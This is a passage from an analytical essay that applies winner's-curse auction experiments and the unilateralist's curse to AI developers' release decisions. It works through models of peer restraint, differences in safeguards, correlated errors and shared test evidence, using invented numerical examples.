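Although they had already played two or three practice rounds, about 40 percent of the beginners went bankrupt, and 82 percent of their winning bids were above the object's average value when the bidder has the highest signal. People with some experience made money in small groups, but the same people lost money in larger ones. They bid more when they had more rivals, even though in this design they should have bid less. Kagel concludes that they had learned what worked in a particular setting without understanding the principle behind it.

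Robert Hansen and John Lott suggested another explanation, that bidders had a reason to gamble because they couldn't lose more than their starting balances. Kagel and Levin replied that nearly all their bidders had enough cash to make this a bad strategy. The incentive to gamble would also have made bidders more aggressive in small groups than in large ones, but the opposite happened. Other researchers then repeated the auctions while giving people a steady income from a second market, which nearly eliminated bankruptcies, and largely confirmed the original results.

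Professional experience didn't help much either. Douglas Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989) recruited managers from the commercial construction industry for auctions in which the lowest bid won a contract, so a bidder could win by underestimating the cost. Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, report that the managers did no better than students. Their likely explanation is that the managers relied on rules of thumb when bidding for real contracts and didn't apply them in the laboratory. Dyer and colleagues expected the winner's curse to be "strongest in the start-up phase of a market" and where participants come and go too quickly to learn.

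### What the oil companies learned

Economists were sceptical when Capen, Clapp and Campbell claimed that oil companies had been overpaying year after year. A more cynical explanation was that complaining about the winner's curse could get rivals to lower their bids. The results of the lease sales are also hard to interpret. Kenneth Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau (1987) found that companies lost money on average on early offshore tracts that attracted seven or more bidders. They preferred to explain these losses by companies underestimating the number of rivals, rather than by a failure to correct for the curse. Most tracts attracted fewer than six bids, and a company that made the right allowance for five rivals would still overpay when nine turned up.

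In a later study of the offshore leases, Hendricks, Joris Pinkse and Porter (2003) found that companies bid closer to what the theory predicts. The oil companies had advantages over laboratory subjects that probably explain at least some of this. They bid on many tracts, eventually learned from drilling how much oil they had bought, and could pay specialists to study their mistakes. Even so, about a decade passed between Atlantic Refining's disastrous purchases in the Gulf of Mexico and a published explanation of them.

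The companies that bid worst may also have run out of money and left. If so, bidding in the oil industry could have improved even if no company learned anything. It is therefore hard to know how much of the improvement came from learning and how much from the worst bidders leaving. The laboratory had a harsher version of the same process, because beginners who went bankrupt could no longer bid.

### People who share a goal

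Bidders compete for profit, whereas the actors in Bostrom and colleagues' model all want the same result. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested people who shared a goal in this way. One of their examples is the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. A single team made the virus and published its genome, which decided the outcome even though other researchers might have held back because of the biosecurity risk.

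The research included eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges considered scenarios in some of the studies, while members of the public played games for money in others. The people who could each impose an outcome on the group shared a goal but had different information about whether the outcome would serve it.

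People often acted when their own information only slightly favored acting, even though others might have known more. They usually did so too often, as the unilateralist's curse would suggest. But they also disliked being solely responsible if things went unexpectedly badly, which sometimes stopped them from taking a step that looked worthwhile. This reluctance reduced the number of mistaken steps when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

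One of the games shows how these two tendencies can nearly cancel out. Baldava's *Unilateralist* reconstructed it as a computer simulation for a 2025 course at the Santa Fe Institute. A prize of one cent or one dollar is equally likely to be in box A or box B. Each player privately receives a hint naming a box and learns the probability that the hint is right, which ranges from 51 to 100 percent. The group opens box A unless at least one player insists on B. Each player decides in advance how reliable a hint for B must be before she will insist.

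A player on her own should follow any hint for B. In a group, she should want a more reliable one, for the same reason as the scientists with the HIV paper. If all n players use the same threshold t, the best choice solves

t/(1 − t) × (t/(2 − t))^(n−1) = 1.

A hint that only just meets the threshold, t, gives the initial odds in favour of B. Each colleague's silence multiplies those odds by t/(2 − t), which is less than one. The threshold should be 67 percent for two players, 74 percent for three, 82 percent for five and 89 percent for ten.

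Baldava approximated people's actual thresholds from Lewis and colleagues' data. The thresholds for a one-cent prize average about 76 percent in groups of three, with wide variation between players, and are almost the same in groups of ten. Three players would therefore be about cautious enough. If the prize was in A, they would wrongly open B about 21 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent if all used the best threshold. Ten players would make this mistake about 54 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent at the best threshold. These percentages come from a rough fit to the data, so they are less reliable than observed rates would be.

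In the same approximation, a one-dollar prize raises the average threshold by about four percentage points. Nothing in the theory explains this, because a wrong choice of either box loses the same prize. Fear of blame could explain it, and would make three players slightly too cautious but still leave ten players not nearly cautious enough. Ten players need to be more careful than three because more people have stayed silent, but someone who mainly fears blame has no reason to become more careful as the group grows. If anything, she may hope that somebody else will also insist on B and share the responsibility.

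The professionals' answers are useful because they make such decisions at work, but the cases were imaginary. The members of the public could win real money, but no more than a dollar in this game. Neither group faced pressure like that on a laboratory director who has spent years on a project and may lose credit for it by waiting.

### A model of the mistake

Eyster and Rabin (2005) describe the error mathematically in *Cursed Equilibrium*. In their model, people correctly predict how often others will take each action, but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. A number χ (chi) measures the error, from 0 for a person who draws the right conclusion from other people's behaviour to 1 for a person who ignores what it implies about their information.

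Suppose a used car costs $1,000 and is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one is worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller, and a bad one is worthless to both. The seller knows which it is, so he'll agree to sell only if it is bad. A buyer with χ = 1 correctly expects the seller to agree half the time, but she doesn't connect his agreement with the quality of the car. She thinks the car is worth $1,500 on average and buys it. In general, a buyer values the car at $1,500 × χ, so she will buy a worthless car if her χ is above two thirds.

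The same reasoning applies to the scientists deciding whether to publish. When there were three who each followed her own signal, the silence of the other two should have lowered a favourable scientist's confidence from 75 to 25 percent. In Eyster and Rabin's model she ends up at

(1 − χ) × 25% + χ × 75%.

If χ is above one half, she thinks publication is more likely to be good than bad, so she publishes. With fifteen scientists, χ has to be above two thirds before they all follow their own signals, because the colleagues' silence is so informative. At χ = 0.5 they would partly correct for the curse, publishing on about 27 percent of favourable signals, and the chance that somebody publishes a harmful paper would be about 65 percent. If they all reasoned correctly, those figures would be 15 percent and 43 percent.

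A partial error of this kind fits the experiments better than perfect reasoning does. Eyster and Rabin find that any χ between 0 and 0.6 fits better in every experiment they analyse, except for one condition of one experiment. A partial error also helps explain why people lose money in the auctions even though they bid closer to the equilibrium than to the bids of someone who makes no correction.

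The error can make people too cautious as well as too bold. Charles Holt and Roger Sherman (1994) had people make offers for a company whose seller knew its value, and people offered too much or too little depending on the range of possible values. A buyer who doesn't realise that a higher offer would attract better companies may offer too little. This result counts against the idea that people overbid just because they enjoy winning. Misreading others' behaviour in this way makes no difference when a person's payoff doesn't depend on what others know, as in a private-value auction.

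Cohen and Li find a difficulty with the model's equilibrium assumption that people know how often others take each action. Knowing this usually requires experience, but people with that much experience should have had time to notice how much their mistakes were costing them. Many of the decisions economists apply the model to also happen only once, such as the sale of a particular company or oil tract.

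Cursed rationalizability still assumes that people make this mistake, but not that they predict each other's behaviour correctly. It starts with every possible action and removes those that a person making the mistake wouldn't choose under any guess about what others will do. It then repeats this step, allowing only guesses that are consistent with the remaining actions, until no more actions can be removed. The prediction is that people will choose from the actions that are left.

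In one of Cohen and Li's examples, which can be told as a story about two firms, the first firm knows whether conditions are good and enters a market only if they are. The second firm knows only that conditions are good with probability 3/4. If both enter, the second firm gains 1. If it enters alone, it loses 1 in good conditions and 5 in bad ones. Since the first firm stays out only when conditions are bad, entering is worth

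3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−5) = −1/2.

The second firm should stay out. If it makes the mistake, it still expects the first firm to stay out a quarter of the time, but thinks conditions would then be as good as usual. It puts its average loss from entering alone at 2 instead of 5 and values entry at 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−2) = +1/4, so it enters. Cohen and Li's method gives that answer even if nobody has played this game before, which makes it more suitable than cursed equilibrium for decisions without precedent.

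Language models make a similar error in auctions. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All five suffered a worse winner's curse in first-price than in second-price auctions, as people do. GPT-5-mini, the only one that reasons at length before it answers, bid almost perfectly when values were private. But the models' errors differed in size from people's, and newer models have superseded all five, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would bid.

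### Few developers, rare decisions and late feedback

Large AI developers resemble the groups that did best in these experiments in that there are only a few of them. Bidders with some experience made a profit in groups of three or four, and Lewis and colleagues found that people who knew the stakes were high showed more restraint when few others could act. But developers often disagree about how high the stakes are, and fear of being blamed for a disaster won't do much to restrain a company that thinks a release is fairly safe. The number of developers able to take a particular step may also grow as the technology spreads, and bidders in Kagel and Levin's auctions adjusted badly when their groups got larger.

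Developers have plenty of practice at releasing models, but learning to judge ordinary releases may not prepare them for the first one that could cause a catastrophe. The construction managers' experience at bidding likewise didn't help them in an unfamiliar auction.

AI developers will probably get worse feedback than bidders in the laboratory or the oil industry. Bidders in the laboratory learned the true value straight away, and many beginners still went bankrupt. A developer may wait years to find out whether a release was a mistake, and if it holds back, it may never learn what would have happened. One harmless release isn't strong evidence that the decision was good, because a risky step can turn out well several times before it goes wrong. Developers also can't count on careless competitors going out of business, as an oil company that overpays for every tract eventually will, because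 other people bear much of the harm from a bad release. A developer that takes a risk and gets lucky may even grow faster than its more careful rivals.

A developer may not know how many others have considered the same step and decided against it. It could then reason correctly but assume too few rivals, as Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau suspected bidders did on the popular oil tracts.

Some experiments suggest that making other people's caution visible would help. In English auctions, where bidders see each other drop out, groups of seven beginners lost about half as much as in first-price auctions. As more people dropped out, the remaining bidders paid less attention to their own signals and more to the latest dropout price. Kagel and Levin also tried announcing the lowest signal before a first-price auction. In groups of six or seven, this lowered the price by an average of $1.79, although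 with fully rational bidders it should have raised the price by about the same amount. Kagel's explanation is that the announcement made the most optimistic bidders more realistic.

A developer that quietly decides against a release gives its competitors no such help. If it announced the decision and explained its reasons, they could learn from it roughly as bidders learn from the price at which a rival drops out. How much they should learn would depend on whether those reasons also applied to them.

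## What changes when an actor's own safeguards alter the result?

A developer may decide against a release because it has concluded that the model would be dangerous in anybody's hands, or that its own security is too weak to stop thieves from copying the model. The first reason should worry every other developer, but the second needn't worry a competitor whose security is much better. The two decisions look alike from outside.

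Bostrom and colleagues' model has no place for this difference, because it gives a step the same value whoever takes it. One extra term is enough to add it. If actor i takes the step, let its value to the world be

Vᵢ = C + Aᵢ.

C, the common component, is the part that is the same whoever acts, such as the harm of showing the world that a dangerous technique works. Aᵢ, the actor-specific component, is the part that depends on actor i taking the step, and better safeguards usually raise it. Zero stands for ordinary safeguards, so a careless developer has a negative Aᵢ. Everyone still wants only the common good. Each actor has a signal Xᵢ, equal to C plus an independent error, and for now everyone also knows every Aᵢ exactly. (This is generous, since a developer can misjudge its own safeguards as easily as it misjudges the step.)

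If all the Aᵢ are equal, this is the unilateralist's curse in its original form. If everyone knows C, each actor only has to check whether her own total is positive and can ignore what the others do, like the collector who wants a painting for her own wall. In all other cases the values are interdependent, because a peer's signal is evidence about C, and C is part of the step's value no matter who takes it.

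Suppose a peer, actor j, goes ahead whenever Xⱼ + Aⱼ is above zero. If it holds back, its signal must have been below −Aⱼ. Actor i is then decisive, and should go ahead only if

Aᵢ > −E[C | Xᵢ, Xⱼ < −Aⱼ].

Actor i's own safeguards determine how bad C can be before i should stop. Good safeguards are therefore a reason for i to go ahead when C is somewhat worse, but not a reason to ignore evidence that C is worse. A peer's restraint can be such evidence, and how much it reveals about C depends on the peer's safeguards.

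### How much a peer's restraint reveals

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose C and the errors each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Before considering anyone else, a developer with a signal of 1 should halve it, as in the earlier threshold calculation, and estimate C at 0.50. The developer then learns that its one peer has held back.

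| Peer's safeguards (Aⱼ) | Chance that the peer holds back | Estimate of C if it does | Developer should act only if Aᵢ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 89% | 0.41 | −0.41 |
| −1 | 66% | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| 0 | 34% | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| +1 | 11% | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| +2 | 2% | −0.48 | 0.48 |

Given its own signal, the developer expects the peer's signal to be around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1.22. A peer with Aⱼ = −2 would need a signal above 2 to go ahead. It would probably have held back anyway, so its restraint is hardly news. A peer with Aⱼ = +1 holds back only if its signal is below −1, which is surprising enough to turn the developer's estimate negative. In symbols, the estimate is

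0.50 − 0.41 × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = −(Aⱼ + 0.5)/1.22,

and φ(z) and Φ(z) are the height of the standard normal curve at z and the area to its left.

When a peer holds back, a developer with ordinary safeguards should still go ahead if the peer's safeguards are worse than its own. If they are equally good, the step is barely worth taking, and if the peer's are better by 1, the developer should hold back too. A well-protected peer's restraint is the strongest evidence in the table because that peer was in the best position to take the step safely, so the developer should not dismiss it as the habit of a careful organisation.

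The evidence is stronger when more peers hold back. If four peers with ordinary safeguards have all held back, the developer's estimate of C falls to −0.54, and if nine have, it falls to −0.97. A developer with Aᵢ = 0.75 should therefore go ahead if four such peers have held back, but not if nine have, so better safeguards weaken the case for deferring to peers without removing it.

These calculations assume a naive peer, which takes its own signal at face value. If the peer halved its signal, as the developer does, the contrast would be sharper. A peer with Aⱼ = +1 would hold back only on a signal below −2, and its restraint would lower the developer's estimate to −0.48. A peer with Aⱼ = −2 would hold back on any signal below 4, and its restraint would leave the estimate at almost 0.50. The peer also ignores what the developer's restraint would imply about C, so the table doesn't describe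 an equilibrium, in which each would allow for the other's reasoning.

### Why the most mistaken developer may be the one that acts

A naive developer acts on the sum of its signal and its safeguards, so a large enough overestimate of C can make up for poor safeguards. Similarly, an overoptimistic survey can make up for high drilling costs among Goeree and Offerman's oil companies. With two bidders, $2 million of extra optimism about the oil counts for as much as $1 million of lower costs, although the optimism shouldn't count at all from society's point of view.

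Goeree and Zhang (2012), in *Inefficient Markets*, describe the general problem, citing a 2001 result by Jehiel and Moldovanu. A market can't be fully efficient if traders weigh their private information against their information about the common value at a different rate from the one that would be best for society. If prices could reveal all traders' information, the common value would add the same known amount to every trader's private value, and the object would go to the right person.

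In the invented example, a naive group can choose badly. Suppose the group has five developers whose safeguards vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, half that of their errors. On average, the most eager developer has safeguards about 0.26 better than the group's, but it overestimates C by about 1.04. Error contributes four times as much to its eagerness as better safeguards do, because the contributions are proportional to the variances (1 and 0.25).

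As in the oil auctions, greater uncertainty about the common part makes the choice worse. Suppose one of two naive developers has safeguards that are better by 1. The developer with worse safeguards is more eager 8 percent of the time if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, 24 percent if it is 1, and 36 percent if it is 2.

Goeree and Offerman expect smaller losses when firms often bid for similar things, as vendors do for places at an annual fair. They expect larger losses in rare sales of radio spectrum for new markets, where nobody knows what demand will be. The first release of a new kind of AI model is more like the spectrum sale.

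One of their remedies would probably work for model releases. If the seller publishes its own estimate of the common value, bidders disagree less, and the lowest-cost company is more likely to win. A more precise estimate helps more. An independent test of a model's dangerous abilities could help in the same way if every developer could read the results, because the remaining differences in how eager developers are to release would come more from their safeguards and less from error.

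Their other remedy, more bidders, carries over less well to AI development. In their model the common value is the average of all the signals, so each company's own estimate counts for less as others join. In one example, the company with the highest estimate and the highest costs outbids two lower-cost rivals when there are eight or fewer bidders, but bids less than either of them once there are twelve. New bidders can therefore improve the result even if they have no chance of winning. But a naive developer gives its own signal full weight no matter how many others there are, so additional developers may bring larger errors as well as better safeguards.

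In *Efficiency in Auctions with Private and Common Values* (2002), Goeree and Offerman tested these predictions by running first-price auctions for real money. Some bidders fell to the winner's curse, but they weighed private and common information roughly as rational bidders would. The auctions were about as inefficient as the theory predicted, which suggests that teaching bidders to avoid the winner's curse would not be enough to get the object to the right company. *Valuation Structure in First-Price and Least-Revenue Auctions* likewise concludes from earlier experiments that first-price auctions with both kinds of value tend to be inefficient, and that inexperienced bidders tend to bid too high to break even.

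A developer who doesn't know a peer's safeguards has similar difficulty interpreting its restraint. Suppose the peer in the table is equally likely to have Aⱼ = −2 or Aⱼ = +1. If it holds back, it has an 89 percent chance of being badly protected (Aⱼ = −2), and the developer's estimate of C falls only from 0.50 to 0.35. A developer with ordinary safeguards would still go ahead. If the peer disclosed its safeguards, the estimate would move to 0.41 for a badly protected peer or −0.20 for a well-protected one, and the developer should hold back if the estimate is −0.20.

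### When a small advantage makes rivals much more cautious

Some auctions greatly magnify small differences between bidders. Klemperer (1997) demonstrates this in *Almost Common Value Auctions* with a classroom exercise called the wallet game. Alice and Bob each have a wallet containing between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only how much is in their own. An auctioneer sells the two wallets together to the higher bidder, who pays the other's bid.

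*Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (Chen, Eden and Wang, 2021) works out what happens to a naive Alice who has $30 in her wallet. She expects Bob to have $50, so she bids $80. If Bob reasons in the same way, she wins only when he has less than she does, $15 on average. The two wallets then contain an average of $45, but she pays Bob's average bid of $65 and loses $20. In the symmetric equilibrium, each of them bids twice the amount in their own wallet. Alice bids $60, which is exactly what the wallets contain if Bob's bid equals hers.

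Now suppose everybody knows that the wallets are worth an extra dollar to Alice, perhaps because she likes the leather. If both bidders in an English auction were about to drop out at the same price, Bob would be indifferent between winning and losing only if that price equalled the money in the two wallets. But the wallets would then be worth a dollar more than the price to Alice, so she would stay in. Bob has to conclude that if she does drop out first, her wallet contains less than he had assumed, so he should drop out earlier himself. The same argument applies at each lower price, until he bids as though her wallet were empty.

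With $30 in his own wallet, Bob bids at most $31 instead of $60, so Alice always wins. *Second-Price Auctions with Asymmetric Payoffs* (Avery and Kagel, 1997), which builds on earlier work by Sushil Bikhchandani, gives formulas for the average price. Under these formulas, a one-dollar advantage lowers the average price from about $67 to at most $51.

Bulow and Klemperer (1998), in *Prices and the Winner's Curse*, find the same effect with three bidders, and write that the two without the advantage face "an enormous winner's curse". They think it helps explain prices in the 1994–95 sale of US mobile phone licences. Pacific Telesis was the natural buyer of the only Los Angeles licence on offer, because it was well known in California and familiar with the local market. It paid less than $26 per resident. In Chicago, where two licences were for sale, each cost about $31 per resident, although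 Los Angeles was the more attractive market. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, though two cities are not much evidence.

The number of licences matters because a bidder in Chicago could win the second licence without outlasting the favourite, so winning it was much less of a warning. In Bulow and Klemperer's model, the favourite's small advantage nearly disappears if two units are for sale and the signals are, for instance, spread evenly over a range. For AI developers, the equivalent warning comes when the best-protected developer has held back and a less protected one is about to go ahead alone.

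People in the laboratory react much less strongly than the theory predicts. Avery and Kagel tested a version of the wallet game with smaller amounts, in which one of the two bidders had a known advantage of $1. The advantaged bidder should have won every auction, but won only 62 percent when the bidders were inexperienced and 71 percent when they were experienced. For the same signal, the advantaged bidder should have bid at least $3 more than the other, but bid only slightly more than $1 above them. When inexperienced bidders faced an advantaged rival, they bid about as much as people did in auctions where nobody had an advantage. As a group, the disadvantaged bidders lost money.

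The theoretical result also depends on the auction format and on how bids are assumed to vary with signals. According to Avery and Kagel, first-price auctions have an equilibrium in which the advantage changes each bid by no more than the size of the advantage. Umbhauer (2015), in *Almost common value auctions and discontinuous equilibria*, shows that even in the second-price wallet game the advantaged bidder needn't always win. The usual proof assumes that a bid rises smoothly with the bidder's signal. If bids can jump, there are other equilibria in which the winner depends on what is in the wallets, and some of these favour the disadvantaged bidder.

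In a release decision, each developer only compares the expected value of its own release with zero, and there is no rising price like the one that drives Bob's bid down step by step. A better-protected peer should still make a developer more cautious. In the invented example, if two developers reason correctly and have equal, ordinary safeguards, the threshold for each is still 0.54. Now suppose one has an advantage of 0.1 and, if both would go ahead, the better-protected one does so and the other stands aside. The better-protected developer should then go ahead on a signal above 0.10, and the other only on one above 0.78. The advantage shifts both thresholds by several times its own size, but the less-protected developer can still go ahead if its signal is high enough.

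With a larger gap of 1, the better-protected developer should go ahead on any signal above about −2.0, and the other only on a signal above about 2.4. The weaker developer will almost never act alone, because if the better-protected developer holds back, it must have seen something alarming.

The better-protected developer learns almost nothing about C from its peer's restraint, because the peer would have held back on almost any signal. Its threshold is therefore −2.0, the same as if it had no peer. It is like the designated decider in Bostrom and colleagues' example, except that it is selected by its safeguards instead of its height, and it makes the mistakes a lone decider would make. If C is −2, its release would do net harm even with its safeguards, but it would go ahead half the time. If the two developers pooled their signals first, it would go ahead 24 percent of the time.

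Avery and Kagel's results suggest that real developers would not divide the decision so cleanly. A developer with weaker safeguards might react to a better-protected rival about as little as the disadvantaged bidders did, and go ahead when the rival's restraint should have persuaded it not to.

### Which consequences depend on who acts

All of this depends on how large the differences in Aᵢ are. Bostrom and colleagues mention gene drives, a technique that makes nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit an altered gene instead of about half. Somebody could release an altered mosquito without others' consent, or publish instructions for making one. A careful team that releases mosquitoes can at least choose the gene and the place and test the insects in cages first, but if it publishes the instructions, it has no control over who follows them.

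Another of their cases is even closer to a pure common value. In the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, staff at the *Progressive* magazine pieced together the mechanism and published it. They thought that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War and that ending it was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. If a more responsible magazine had printed the same article, a government that wanted a bomb would have learned just as much. So the *Progressive* could not reasonably have dismissed other people's silence by claiming to be more responsible than they were.

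For an AI model, limited access belongs mainly to the actor-specific component. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can choose its customers, refuse dangerous requests, look for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Two developers with equally capable models can differ greatly in how well they do this. But limited access doesn't always raise Aᵢ, because it also reduces the benefits. A medical model that only ten hospitals may use will do less good than one open to every doctor.

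Good security lowers the chance that somebody steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. If a theft would do harm worth 50, a developer with a 2 percent chance of theft expects to cause harm worth 1, and a developer with a 20 percent chance expects to cause harm worth 10. That difference of 9 belongs to the actor-specific component. Once thieves have a copy, it makes little difference which developer they stole it from. The same is true if a developer publishes the weights itself, so when two developers publish equally capable models, their security and rules for customers make little difference to which is safer.

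Published methods belong mainly to the common component. If a paper explains how to give a model a dangerous ability, other groups can follow it however careful the group that published it was. The developer can release the model and keep the method secret, but that is a different step with its own C, and other developers could take it too.

Imitation is harder to prevent, because a release can show that something is possible even if the developer explains nothing. Competitors may then put more money into the same line of research, or train their own models on the released model's answers. Limited access may slow this down by giving outsiders less to study. It can't do much about the news that the model exists, and a developer with an excellent safety record may attract more imitators than an obscure one. (Whether a developer should hold back if a rival would soon make the same release anyway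 is a separate question.)

The same safeguards can prevent much of a release's harm or little of it, depending on the source of the harm. Nobody with ordinary safeguards should make a release with benefits worth 7 and harms worth 10. But one developer might be able to prevent 90 percent of the harm from customers who misuse the model, and none of the harm from imitation. If misuse accounts for 6 of the 10 and imitation for 4, the developer's safeguards prevent harm worth 5.4, and the release is worth +2.4. If misuse accounts for only 1 and imitation for 9, they prevent harm worth 0.9, and the release is worth −2.1.

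The example also shows that the model is simplified. Because Aᵢ is fixed, bad news about C lowers the value of release by the full amount, however good the developer's safeguards are. But safeguards often prevent a share of the harm, so they prevent more when the danger is greater. Suppose a peer's restraint leads the developer to raise its estimate of the harm from misuse from 6 to 9. With ordinary safeguards, the developer should lower the value of its release by 3, but if it can prevent 90 percent of the misuse, it should lower the value by only 0.3. If it instead raises its estimate of the harm from imitation by 3, it should lower the value by the full 3 in either case. A developer with tight control over access can therefore largely discount a peer's fear of misuse by customers, but it should take the peer's fear of imitation as seriously as any other developer would.

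## What do correlated errors and shared evidence change?

The calculations so far assume that each developer's error is independent of the others'. That is hard to believe of companies that read the same papers, run many of the same tests and hire from one another. If they all rely on a test that misses a danger, they will all tend to underestimate the risk.

Suppose five actors have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. Each error can then be split into a part S that all five share and a part Uᵢ of the actor's own, both with a standard deviation of 1:

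errorᵢ = √ρ × S + √(1−ρ) × Uᵢ.

Only the actors' own parts of the errors determine who is most optimistic, so the highest error averages √(1−ρ) × 1.16. Averaging the five estimates cancels much of the actors' own parts but none of the shared part, so the variance of the average error is ρ + (1−ρ)/5. The last two columns of the table give the chance that the group takes a harmful step with V* = −1.

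| Correlation | Highest error | Variance of the average error | Harmful step if each follows her own estimate | Harmful step if they pool estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 0.20 | 58% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 41% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 26% | 15% |

Correlated errors make the unilateralist's curse milder, because five actors with correlated errors behave more like a single actor, who takes this step 16 percent of the time. But correlation also makes pooling opinions a weaker remedy. At a correlation of 0.9, actors who pool their opinions do barely better than one actor deciding alone. At 0.5, five opinions are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth slightly less than two.

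The danger is that the actors won't notice this. The developer in the last section estimated the common component C at 0.50 from its own signal of 1. If four peers also have signals of 1, it should raise its estimate to 0.83 when the errors are independent, but only to 0.52 when their correlation is 0.9, because the five signals together then contain hardly more information than one.

When errors are correlated, a developer should discount its peers' agreement much more heavily than their disagreement. If four peers with ordinary safeguards all hold back, the developer's estimate falls to −0.54 with independent errors, −0.25 at a correlation of 0.5, and −0.01 at 0.9. Peers who share nearly all of a developer's errors will seldom disagree with it, but when four of them do, the part of the developer's error that they don't share was probably unusually large.

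### Similar safeguards and similar mistakes about them

Developers may share errors about C, and their safeguards may also be similar in quality, perhaps because they buy security from the same firms. When a peer's safeguards are hidden, this similarity affects how much a developer can infer about C from the peer's restraint. In the last section's example, the peer was equally likely to be well or badly protected, and its restraint lowered the developer's estimate of C only from 0.50 to 0.35. Suppose the developer is well protected and knows that its peer is 90 percent likely to be equally well protected. The same restraint should then lower the estimate to 0.09, because poor protection is a less likely explanation. Similar safeguards therefore make restraint more informative about C, which is the opposite of the effect of similar errors.

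Developers may also misjudge their own safeguards, possibly in similar ways. If their mistakes are unrelated, a peer that holds back after finding a hole in its security gives others no reason to doubt theirs. If two developers use the same supplier or the same test, the discovery is a warning about both. A developer can't dismiss that warning by claiming its own security is better if the claim rests on the same test that missed its peer's hole.

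A developer shouldn't take much comfort from peers that go ahead, because their tests may all fail in the same way. Suppose five developers' safeguards share a serious weakness, and a test misses such a weakness one time in ten. All five developers will miss it about once in 100,000 times if their tests fail independently, but once in ten if they all use one test that fails in the same way each time.

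### Publishing the evidence

One response is to give everybody better evidence. Milgrom and Weber proved that, when signals are affiliated, the seller of a single object earns more on average by committing in advance to publish what it knows. Economists call this the linkage principle. A bidder profits from knowing something its rivals don't, and public information narrows that advantage. It also reduces the winner's curse, because bidders rely less on their own estimates.

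In the earlier second-price auction of a $100 million lease, two companies bid their own estimates and the price averaged about $89 million. Suppose the government publishes a third survey of the same quality. Each company should bid as if its rival's estimate equals its own, so it gives two thirds of the weight to its own estimate and one third to the public one. The lower bid is then closer to the lease's true value, and the average price rises to about $92 million. A public survey with half the standard error would raise it to about $96 million.

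The commitment matters because if a seller published only flattering surveys, bidders would take its silence for bad news. The principle helped persuade the US Federal Communications Commission to sell radio spectrum in open, ascending auctions, although the commission's advisers worried that this format would make collusion easier, and some bidders did collude. Motty Perry and Philip Reny later showed that the principle can fail when a seller offers several objects. It also assumes that bidders already allow for the winner's curse. In Kagel and Levin's larger groups, public information lowered the price by making the most optimistic bidders more cautious.

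A model release has no seller who wants a high price, but a shared test can still improve the decision. Suppose the five developers start with independent errors and somebody publishes a test result whose error is independent of theirs and equally large. Each developer averages the result with its own estimate and releases the model if the average is above zero. For V* = −1, the chance of a harmful release falls from 58 to 24 percent. Using the shared result gives the developers' errors a correlation of 0.5 but also makes them smaller, so correlation alone is not a reason to avoid good shared evidence.

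The downside appears when the test is badly wrong. If it overstates the release's value by 2, that error alone raises the developers' estimates to zero on average, and there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of them goes ahead.

Developers can also count the test more than once. If each of the five announces only its final estimate and the group averages them, the test makes up half of the result, and the chance of a harmful release is about 3 percent. That chance falls below 1 percent if they share their original estimates and count the test once. Sharing the evidence behind their estimates is therefore more useful to developers than sharing only their conclusions.

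The linkage principle also assumes that publication doesn't change the object. Publishing a survey doesn't alter how much oil is in the ground, but a report on how testers drew a dangerous ability out of a model may help somebody else do the same. Publication is then itself risky, and companies that have all run the test face the unilateralist's curse when deciding whether to publish the report. They could instead publish the verdict and give the method only to people who need to check it. But peers can't tell from the verdict alone whether it rests on evidence they have already counted, so the publisher should at least say where the test came from.

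### When nobody knows how many others could act

Bidders often don't know how many rivals they have. Lauermann and Speit (2023), in *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors*, show that winning is then also evidence that few others took part, which makes it weaker evidence that the winner overestimated the value.

In their model, the object's value is either high or low, and the number of bidders follows a Poisson distribution, a standard way to describe the number of independent arrivals. A bidder learns nothing about the value from winning if her signal is the best possible, because she would win whatever the others had seen, or if it is the worst possible, because she wins only when nobody else came. The winner's curse is strongest for signals between these extremes. In one example, with nine rivals on average, a bidder whose signal favours neither value should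 lower the probability of a high value from 50 to about 25 percent if she learns that her signal is the highest.

Uncertainty about the number of rivals can make a slightly lower bid safer, which Lauermann and Speit call a "winner's blessing". When many bidders are expected, bidders with different signals submit the same bid, so the bid no longer shows how optimistic each of them was.

The scientists deciding whether to publish face a simpler version of the problem. In the earlier example, each scientist's signal was right 75 percent of the time. A scientist with a favourable signal, whose two colleagues followed their own signals and stayed silent, put the chance that publication was good at 25 percent. If she instead knows only that the number of colleagues who could publish follows a Poisson distribution with an average of two, the chance that nobody else publishes is e^(−2 × 0.75), or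 22 percent, if publication is good, and e^(−2 × 0.25), or 61 percent, if it is bad. Silence therefore counts less than 3 to 1 against publication instead of 9 to 1, and she puts the chance that it is good at 52 percent.

She might still be right to publish, because the silence could mean that she has no colleagues in her position. This possibility matters little in a large group. With fourteen colleagues on average, the chance that publication is good is about 0.3 percent, which is far higher than if she knew there were exactly fourteen but still too low to justify publishing. A developer likewise needs to know whether its peers decided against a release or were never able to make it.

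### How alike are frontier developers' errors?

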